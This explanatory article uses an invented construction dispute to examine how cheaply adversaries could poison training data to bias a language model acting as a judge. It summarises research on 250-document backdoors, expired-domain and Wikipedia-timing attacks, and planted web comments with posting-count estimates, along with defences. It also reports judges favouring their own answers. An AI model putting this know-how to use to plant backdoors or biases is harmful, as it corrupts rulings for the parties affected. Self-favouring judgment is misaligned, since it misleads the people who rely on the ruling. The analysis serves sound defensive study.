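# How cheaply adversaries can bias an AI model used as a neutral judge

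## What an AI judge is and where its rulings come from

An AI judge is a language model used to decide a question between parties with opposed interests, or to draft the decision. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text. To use one as a judge, somebody gives it the case papers and instructions on how to rule, then treats its output as the ruling.

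One proposed use of an AI judge is to settle prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens and someone has to declare whether it did. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, written by Stanford political economist Andrew Hall for the venture capital firm a16z crypto, proposes that a language model make that declaration. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an AI arbitrator for small construction cases argued on documents alone, with a human arbitrator who finalizes the award. AI developers also routinely use models to grade other models, and the companies whose products are being ranked have a stake in the results.

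Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure as one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material under judgment, C is the context around it (mostly the instructions), ⊕ joins the two into a single input, P is the model, and E is the ruling, which may be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two options or a pick from a longer list. The formula shows where someone could cheat. A party can tamper with x by forging an invoice or slipping hidden instructions into a filing, and whoever runs the system can tamper with C. The model's maker settles P before the case reaches the judge, and both sides get the same P, which is why the model looks neutral and why tampering with P would be so valuable.

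Part of Hall's argument is that a model has no money in the market and "can't be bribed". Poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change how the model later behaves. Hall treats it as possible but costly and uncertain. Many people go further and believe that a large model has too much training data for one party to steer it. Fortune (2025) called it a common assumption that models grow more resistant to poisoning as they get larger.

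Earlier research encouraged that belief. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that previous experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data, 0.1% in one case. That share is unrealistic for large models. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained took in 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and 0.1% of that is 260 million. Their own planted documents were about 1,680 tokens each, so an attacker would need to get some 155,000 documents of that length into the training set. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, a figure that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites for a much larger system, the attacker would need about 6.5 million. If success depended on the share, a single supplier or trader would have no chance. Souly and colleagues argue that it depends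 on the absolute number of documents instead.

### The stages of training

Everything a model does with a case comes from its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. Training adjusts these numbers. Engineers don't write a view on late deliveries into the model, so if it favours suppliers, that bias came from training or from someone who altered the weights directly.

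Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model in batches. After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant and an even worse judge because it has learned to imitate web pages rather than follow instructions.

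Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the model into an assistant or a judge. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case questions paired with good answers. Preference training comes next. People compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer uses those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In reinforcement learning, the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is itself a kind of judge, so a bias in it can pass into the models it helps to train. A firm that wants a specialist model may add another round of training, as AAA-ICDR did with its own past construction awards.

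In NIST's sketch of this pipeline, the web text is large in quantity and low in quality, and the later material is the reverse. Far fewer people get to write the later examples. Because there are also far fewer of these examples, a bad one is easier to spot, but there are fewer good ones to offset it.

### Who could interfere

NIST sorts attackers by what they control. Two of its categories, control of training data and control of the model itself, apply before a case begins. In practice, four possible attackers fit these categories.

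An outsider has the least access, but can put text on the web and hope that it ends up in the pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes this kind of attacker, who posts comments on other people's web pages without knowing which pages a crawler will collect, and without access to the training code, data or weights.

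Data contractors write or label the examples for post-training. Developers sometimes source this work from large numbers of people. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that an adversary could infiltrate this workforce, but they add that there is less research on how this would work in practice.

Many firms that want an AI judge will get a finished model from a distributor instead of training one from scratch, and perhaps fine-tune it on their own cases. The distributor can supply an altered model, and NIST cites research in which behaviour planted in a pretrained model persisted after the buyer fine-tuned it.

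The developer, or an employee with enough access, controls every stage. Biasing the judge adds little cost because the training run is happening anyway, so the main deterrent is the risk of getting caught.

The belief that vast training data protects a model from tampering is relevant only to outsiders. The size of the web does not protect against someone who writes post-training examples or ships the finished weights.

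### A dispute over late steel

Suppose two invented firms, a building contractor called Tellwick and a steel supplier called Orsby, disagree over a late delivery of beams. The beams arrived nineteen days late, so Tellwick withheld $80,000. Orsby answers that a port closure caused the delay and that the contract excuses delays outside its control. Legal fees would use up most of the $80,000, so the two firms agree to let an AI judge decide the dispute from written documents alone. A fair arbitrator could rule for either firm.

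Orsby wants to win this case and the next fifty like it. For Orsby, poisoning means getting material into the judge's training data before the judge receives the dispute. Each text Orsby writes or alters for this purpose is a poisoned document. Orsby might try to plant two things.

One kind of bias is untriggered, meaning that the model prefers one side in all its answers on the matter. It might favour suppliers' accounts of late deliveries, or Orsby's word over other firms', whoever asks and however they put the question. Graf and colleagues planted such preferences in small models, using three pairs, one of which was Boeing over Airbus. They then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the preferred firm than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

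The alternative is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a name, a phrase or a circumstance. Without the trigger, the model treats Tellwick and Orsby as evenly as before, so ordinary evaluation can miss the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues note. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. In most uses of a model, the attacker has to find a way to get the trigger into the input. This is easier in a dispute, because each party writes a good part of the file.

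A backdoor is hard to distinguish from an untriggered bias when the planted rule is just "Orsby wins", because Orsby's name then looks like a trigger. Checking where else the preference appears helps to tell them apart. A model that praises Orsby in any conversation about steel has an untriggered bias. If it is balanced about Orsby everywhere except in a draft award, it has a backdoor triggered by ruling on a case.

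### What "cheap" would have to mean

Whether Orsby could do this cheaply depends on whether the text can get in, how much of it Orsby needs, and whether the effect lasts until the ruling. Even if one of these keeps the cost low, the others may not.

Most of what people post on the web never reaches a model. Crawlers miss it, extraction tools strip it out, or filters discard the page. The inclusion probability is the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final training data. Graf and colleagues estimate it at 0.13% for comments planted across the web at large. At that rate, Orsby would have to try about 770 pages, most of them without a comment section, for each comment that got in. Anthropic, the AI developer that took part in Souly and colleagues' experiments, thinks attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get text into the training data, more than by how many documents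 they need.

The number of documents an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Souly and colleagues' main experiments taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether more complex behaviour follows the same pattern. A lean towards suppliers in close cases is subtler than gibberish, so it may require a different number. If an attacker needs n documents in the training data and each page has probability p of being included, the attacker must plant about n/p pages.

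The effect then has to last. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, with 1.3 billion parameters, the smallest amount of poison (0.001% of the tokens) moved the planted preference by 11.2 percentage points after pretraining. After fine-tuning on clean examples, 2.3 points remained. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training weakened a backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Orsby also runs the risk that the operator will replace the model before the case comes up, which no experiment of this kind covers. A data contractor or a distributor comes in later and avoids much of this loss.

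### An untampered judge is not neutral either

Even if Orsby plants nothing, Tellwick still does not get a neutral judge. The judge already has biases, and any planted bias has to be compared with them.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure biases in AI judges. They took pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one, and added an irrelevant cue that should pull a biased judge towards the worse one. For example, they might give the worse answer more attractive formatting, a citation or a more confident tone. In other tests, they added a note that most people preferred the worse answer, or opened the better answer with a statement of the writer's race or gender. For most kinds of cue, a separate model rechecked the pairs, and the team removed those where the edit seemed to have changed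 which answer was better. That left 4,504 test cases covering twelve kinds of bias. A judge's score is the share of its originally correct rulings that became wrong after the cue was added.

Scoring it this way separates bias from error. A judge that misunderstands a delivery clause has made an error, but it is biased if it gets the clause right on plain paper and wrong under a professional-looking letterhead.

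Share of correct rulings that flipped, for four of the eighteen judges:

| Judge | All cues | Formatting | Claimed majority view | Order of answers | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 12.7% |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 21.7% |
| Prometheus-7B | 42.4% | 53.2% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 30.1% |

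Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall score of the eighteen models, and Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned to judge, had the highest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist these cues better than models tuned for judging. That comparison is not quite fair, because the tuned judges were all small. The best of them, Selene, scored 23.9%, between two general models of about the same size (22.2% and 26.9%).

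The 10.2% also overstates the cues' effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model switched from right to wrong in 384 cases, but it also switched from wrong to right in 291, against the direction of the cue. Much of this switching looks like inconsistency on close calls. GPT-3.5-Turbo switched from right to wrong in 1,087 cases and from wrong to right in only 118, which shows a real effect from the cues.

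All of these models are old by now. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. It showed them each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first-placed answer's win rate differed from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, so newer models are often less biased, but not reliably so. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst order bias, yet they almost always gave the same ruling when a test was repeated, so a judge can be consistent and still be biased.

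Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that when human raters called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Some of those judges were older models. Still, length may matter most when the merits are equal, and in cases like Tellwick's they nearly are.

Self-preference is the natural bias most like a planted one, because it benefits a particular party. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average.

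Both sides can at least learn of natural biases and respond to them. An operator can run each case in both orders, and Tellwick can format its filings as well as Orsby does. But only Orsby would know about a bias it had planted, and the size of the bias would not reveal it. The measures differ, but the 2.3 points left in Graf and colleagues' model are fewer than the 8.3 by which GPT-5.4 deviated on order alone. Graf and colleagues could detect the 2.3 points because they had also trained a model of the same size without the poison, a comparison that neither Tellwick nor its auditor would normally have.

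## Getting planted text into web-scale training data

Orsby's text can bias a judge only if it first gets into the training data. For years, researchers studied poisoning by altering a dataset themselves, training a model on it and measuring the damage, without addressing how an outsider could make the change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do it and puts the cost of one at $60.

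### Buying expired domains

Many large datasets of captioned images contain the images' web addresses instead of the images themselves, because distributing copies would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from those addresses. Someone who downloads the pictures two years later may not get the ones that the compilers of the list saw.

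When a domain name's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and control what every old address on that domain returns. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that lapsed domains held between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images. By first buying the domains with the most images per dollar, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or of the similar COYO-700M, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already that exposed when it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some had lapsed in the meantime.

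An attacker can succeed with less than 0.01% of a dataset. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each picture they wanted a model to get wrong. An image-recognition model trained on this copy gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target pictures. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as obscene.

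The team also bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the incoming requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already tried this and found none.

This route changes the pictures and leaves the captions alone, so it is of little use to Orsby, whose judge reads text.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

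The other route, which does work on text, is through Wikipedia. The site forbids crawling of its live pages and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month, which many developers train on. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is in place when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently.

The program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. They also found that about 32% of the edits that volunteers undid had stood for more than an hour. From this, they estimated that an attacker could get 6.5% of bad edits into the English copy. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 were more exposed than English, mainly because a smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy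 and the timing is easier to predict.

The team estimated these figures from past records without making any edits, and expects that account bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. Even at 6.5%, planting that many would take about 3,800 Wikipedia edits, and editors would surely notice so many edits praising one steel supplier.

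### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested a standard fix. The maintainer publishes the list with a hash of each image, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The downloader then discards any file whose hash doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes, and the team added an optional check to the downloading tool that generated about three quarters of the traffic they had logged.

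The hash check is optional because it discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and re-encode images, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Many users would rather keep the 1.8 million images that fail the check. Three large datasets released after the paper included no hashes.

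For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors clean it up. Holding it for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Two years later, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and others, published guidance that still listed both routes as risks and urged collectors such as Wikipedia to randomize or lengthen their copying.

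Even a perfect fix for Wikipedia would protect only a small part of a language model's training data. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and nobody has trusted originals to compare those pages against.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues looked for a way into that larger part. Many web pages let strangers add text at the bottom, so they asked what happens to a planted comment between the page and the finished training set. They split the inclusion probability into three factors:

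P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that a page accepts comments. The second is the chance that the comment on such a page remains after a program reduces the page to plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

To measure the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release for comment software and found it on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved copies of those pages, replaced real comments with their own, extracted the text with the tool Dolma 3 uses, and ran it through the Dolma 3 filters. The filters first apply simple rules about length, repetition and odd symbols, then check that the text is in English, and finally use a small model to score the quality of the writing.

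| Step | Share that gets through | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English test | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes quality score | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5%, and the whole chain lets through 0.13%. That is small, but 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

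The filters score whole pages. A comment of 37.5 words, the average length here, is a small part of most pages, so whether it survives depends mainly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival did not significantly improve. Better writing therefore won't help Orsby much, but a false comment on a good page is likely to get through.

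### Why advertisements failed

Buying ads failed as a way to plant text in Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay an ad network to put words on thousands of pages whose owners never review them. The networks insert ads when a visitor's browser loads the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the code that does this. Graf and colleagues found no text ads among more than a million ad slots in the archive, and about 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

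Some crawlers do run the code, so the team reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the slots then filled, but usually inside a sealed frame that the surrounding page can't read. A further 5.6% contained readable text, but it was mostly Google's own suggested links, plus some stray code, and no advertiser had written any of it.

The test left out sponsored articles because they are hard to place in bulk, since a publisher has to approve each one. A firm that needs only a few hundred documents might be able to place that many.

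### What survives rewriting

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This should be a good defence against planted text, since little of the original wording remains. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison, each in at least 250 pages that had passed all the filters, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the pages in the style of Wikipedia.

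Rewriting by a model removed almost all of the crude poison. Gibberish meant to follow a trigger survived on 1.2% of pages, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived on 1.0%. Claims that one company is better than another survived on 65.3%. Such claims can survive even when the rewriting works as intended, because a good paraphrase of a false claim still makes the claim.

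That is a problem for anyone relying on rewriting to protect an AI judge, because Orsby would plant claims like "Orsby's delivery records are reliable." If rewriting removes a third of those claims, Orsby needs about 50% more pages to have the same effect.

A backdoor is more fragile. The fourth kind of poison paired a nonsense trigger with harmful answers. The answers survived on 70.0% of pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%. The experiment didn't cover triggers that look like ordinary words, such as a company's name, which a paraphrase would probably keep.

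### How many pages Orsby would need

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an adversary has to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set (250 divided by 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and think automated posting could handle that many.

The figure of 190,000 pages overstates the work in one way, because most of those pages have no comment section and a program can skip them. About 4% of posted comments make it into the training data (71.9% of 5.5%), so Orsby would have to post only about 6,300.

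In another way it understates the work, because many comment sections require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software accepted posts without an account. If Orsby posts only on pages like those, it has to search about 850,000 pages to place its 250 documents.

A bigger problem is that a comment holds far less poisoned text than the documents Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, almost all of them poison, for a total of 420,000. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, in the middle of a page about something else, so an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to plant the same amount.

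Graf and colleagues provide a further check on the 250 figure. They trained models on planted comments, but measured the dose as a share of all tokens. Their largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its smallest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,400 comments.

| Amount to match | Comments that must get in | Comments to post | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
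| The tokens in those 250 documents | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6.5 million |
| Smallest dose in the comment experiments | 10,400 | 260,000 | 8 million |

Nobody has tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues kept the average document length the same in their main experiments, so doubling one number doubled the other. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned text in enough separate steps, which would favour the document count and the cheaper first row. But their documents taught a model to produce gibberish, and only the last row rests on an experiment with comments and preferences. Most of that preference disappeared after fine-tuning.

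All three rows also assume that the amount of poison needed stays the same as models grow. If planting a preference instead requires a fixed share of tokens, 0.001% of an 11-trillion-token training set is 110 million tokens. Orsby would need 2.2 million comments in the data, which would mean trying about 1.7 billion pages. The common belief that large models have too much data to poison would then be right, at least for comments.

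The figure of around 190,000 pages for an outsider is best read as a low estimate, because it assumes that a short comment is as effective as a full document and that a preference is as easy to plant as gibberish.

### How solid is the 0.13%?

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, since that could have harmed the sites and their users. They tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress with default settings. WordPress runs 85% of the comment sections they found. A real site may have a spam filter or a moderator that doesn't show up in a saved copy of the page. Any such protection lowers the first factor, so 3.4% is probably too high.

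The filtering figure comes from one open pipeline, so it could be too high or too low. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a sample of 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through the published filters of three other training sets. C4's filters kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. If pages with comments are kept at the same rate as other pages, getting 250 comments included would take roughly 70,000 pages under C4's filters and 5 million under DCLM's, though the DCLM estimate rests on a handful of surviving pages. The leading AI companies use their own crawlers and filters and publish little about either, so outsiders can't tell where they fall in that range.

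Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence of planted text in a real training set, which the comment study lacks. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed junk to AI companies' crawlers. A crawler trap generates an endless maze of meaningless pages to waste the crawler's time. A poisoning service called Poison Fountain generates plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. The team found eight web addresses that people had publicly said were running such tools, and checked what Common Crawl had saved from them.

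From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of the eight addresses. Most came from one trap, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Common Crawl stored no junk from the other five, partly because one blocked AI crawlers and another built its pages in the browser.

The team then searched part of FineWeb for pages from the trap. Common Crawl had captured 36 of them in the two 2025 crawls the team searched, and one was in the finished dataset, with a timestamp that matched the original capture to the second. When the team ran the trap's archived pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived. At that rate, about one of the 36 pages would be expected to survive. One page is very little evidence, but it suggests that estimates from simulated filtering, like the 5.5% for comments, are not grossly wrong.

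These were whole pages on the operators' own sites, so no comment form was involved. Orsby could also publish ordinary pages on its own website, and they could be any length. If they survived at FineWeb's average rate of 8.7%, about 2,900 crawled pages would put 250 into the data. But they would all be on one domain under Orsby's name, where a developer could remove them with one rule and Tellwick's lawyers could read them.

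### Filters check form

Filtering removes most of the web, but it wasn't designed as a security measure. Zhang and colleagues had three people check 322 documents from the Poison Fountain service for invented facts, broken logic and similar faults, and they found at least one fault in 68% of the documents. The published filters behind StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Among the code samples the three people had checked, 66.5% were faulty before filtering, and 65.2% of those that passed the filters were faulty.

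The results for text varied more. C4's filters kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM's 0.1%. Most of the text was written like technical documentation, and a rule about how many words must contain a letter removed real documentation at an even higher rate, so the low figures don't show that those filters caught the errors. The team also tested poison from three published attacks known to work on models. It passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same text.

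Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the junk, so they can't say whether it does harm once it is in the training data. They do show that none of these pipelines has a filter that checks whether text is true, so a well-written false statement about late steel deliveries would not be removed for being false.

### Keeping planted text out

Graf and colleagues suggest that text extractors separate comments from the main page, then either drop them or filter them on their own. Dropping them is the most direct defence against planted comments and would bring the second factor close to zero. It would also discard any useful text in the comments, and nobody has measured how much would be lost.

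They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating new user-written text as suspect. This would flag nearly all honest comments, because they are also posted after the page is published. It would work better combined with a search for the same claim on thousands of unrelated pages. The duplicate filter in their tests removed nothing, presumably because it compared whole documents and the pages around the comments were all different.

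A third proposal is to give less weight to pages with open comment forms. Website owners could also require accounts, limit how often people can post, and moderate comments. Since one piece of software runs most comment sections, changing its default settings would affect much of the web. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these defences.

Carlini and colleagues also considered trusting a statement on the open web only if many websites agree on it. That would stop an attacker who controls one website, but it could backfire against planted comments, because thousands of them can look much like agreement among many websites.

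Hashes don't help here either. They can reveal changes made to a file after it was hashed, but a planted comment is already on the page when the crawler first arrives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends going further and keeping full provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it, in a signed log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. With such a record, a developer who learned of Orsby's campaign could at least find the affected pages and train the next model without them.

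A firm that buys a finished judge can't apply any of these defences itself. Under the same guidance, such buyers should ask the model's developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. An honest developer could certify this even if Orsby's comments were in the data, as long as nobody had found them.

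## The experiment in which 250 documents were enough

The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues. They trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training data grows.

The team trained models of four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times to allow for chance.

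Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, which read as gibberish. The team chose gibberish because they could test for it at any point in pretraining, whereas many other planted behaviours show up only after fine-tuning.

### Measuring gibberish

The team gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens of the text, then

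perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave each token in a text a 1 in 20 chance would have a perplexity of 20 on that text. Fluent text has low perplexity because most words follow naturally from the ones before, while random tokens have high perplexity. In this experiment, the text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger.

Results with 250 poisoned documents, with the rises read from the curves that Anthropic published:

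| Model size | Training tokens | Poison's share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

Using 100 documents failed at every model size. With 500, all four sizes ended with rises of about 355 to 460. Doubling the number of documents from 250 to 500 made the gibberish clearly worse only in the smallest model, but it made the backdoor appear earlier in training at every size.

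The curves also suggest why 100 poisoned documents were too few. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The threshold is therefore between 100 and 250, and the team tested no number in between.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The same number of poisoned documents, 250, worked on both the smallest and the largest model. If success had depended on their share of the training data, and 250 were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. When the number needed is fixed, adding clean text gives no protection, and collecting that text from more of the web gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

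Souly and colleagues explain the result with two effects that roughly cancel out. More clean text may dilute the poison a little, but larger models learn from fewer examples. The smallest model's later start fits this explanation.

In the main comparison, model size and the amount of training data grew together, so it can't separate their effects. Extra runs kept the model the same size and used half or twice the data. Over that fourfold range, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so diluting them with more clean text had little effect, even without a larger model to offset it. A likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model a different response to the trigger.

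### Other behaviours and other stages of training

The team then tried a backdoor that leaves the text fluent. They used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published copies saved throughout training. They resumed training from the halfway point, mixing in examples that switched from English to German after a trigger. These poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and success again depended on how many of them the model had seen.

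When the poisoned examples were packed more densely into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. The timing of the poisoning made little difference. The team poisoned copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches, and all three reached a high attack success rate after four batches made up entirely of poison. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples each, so each copy took about 4,100 poisoned examples, not 250.

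Further clean training weakened this backdoor, quickly at first and then more slowly. It also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon stopped this. After clean training, an auditor would therefore be less likely to find a backdoor by happening to try a phrase similar to its trigger.

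The team fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They taught Llama to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German on more than 80% of triggered questions after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. According to the curve the team fitted to those runs, a hundred times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a sixth.

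The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. A firm that fine-tunes its own judge would therefore gain more protection from a lower learning rate than from a larger set of past cases, although a lower rate also slows the learning the firm wants.

One data contractor could write fifty to ninety examples in a few days. This result applies more directly to an AI judge than any other in the study, because the team worked on finished models, one of them a commercial product.

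### Damage to overall quality

The poisoning does little harm to the model's general ability. One poisoned copy of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of the eight standard tests that Souly and colleagues ran.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied that general harm directly. It is easy to mistake their result for evidence about backdoors, because they also used triggers, gibberish and perplexity. But they measured perplexity on clean text that contained no trigger. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with and without poison, and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows a power law:

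Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the data, though both change with the size of the model and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues also use mathematics to investigate why a is not a whole number. They prove that if the training loss changes smoothly with ε around the best clean model, a should be 2, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. They then show in a simplified model that data with many rare but influential examples can produce a fractional exponent.

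The share of poisoned data matters in this law, but that doesn't contradict the 250-document result. Halder and colleagues say they did not measure whether a backdoor works, and they used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor studies do. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor but far too few to noticeably lower the model's overall quality.

### From gibberish to a ruling

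A gibberish award would do little to help Orsby win a case, because both parties would notice it at once and the operator would run the case again or give it to a person. It would help Tellwick more, since Tellwick is holding the $80,000 and gains from delay.

A planted ruling for Orsby has to read like any other award, so its perplexity would look normal. A researcher would instead have to count how often Orsby wins close cases with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested nothing like that. Switching to German is closer to what Orsby needs, because the text stays fluent, but any reader would notice the change of language.

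The best evidence on harder behaviours comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers also worked on the 250-document study. The team planted documents in pretraining data that were meant to make a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. They built models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them after full post-training. They counted a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

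With 250 documents, the attack success rate was 0.0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was never above 1.4%. With 50,000, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

These documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held only an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. That can't explain the whole difference in results, because 2,500 of them held slightly more text than the 250 gibberish documents and still had almost no effect. Some of the failure may come from post-training, which the gibberish models never went through.

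The 50,000-document results fit neither the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of documents nor the idea that it needs a fixed share of the training data. A fixed number would give similar success rates at all three model sizes, and a fixed share would give the highest rate for the smallest model, which trained on the least text. But each figure comes from a single run, and runs varied widely. When the team repeated a run of the middle model three times with about 500,000 documents, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

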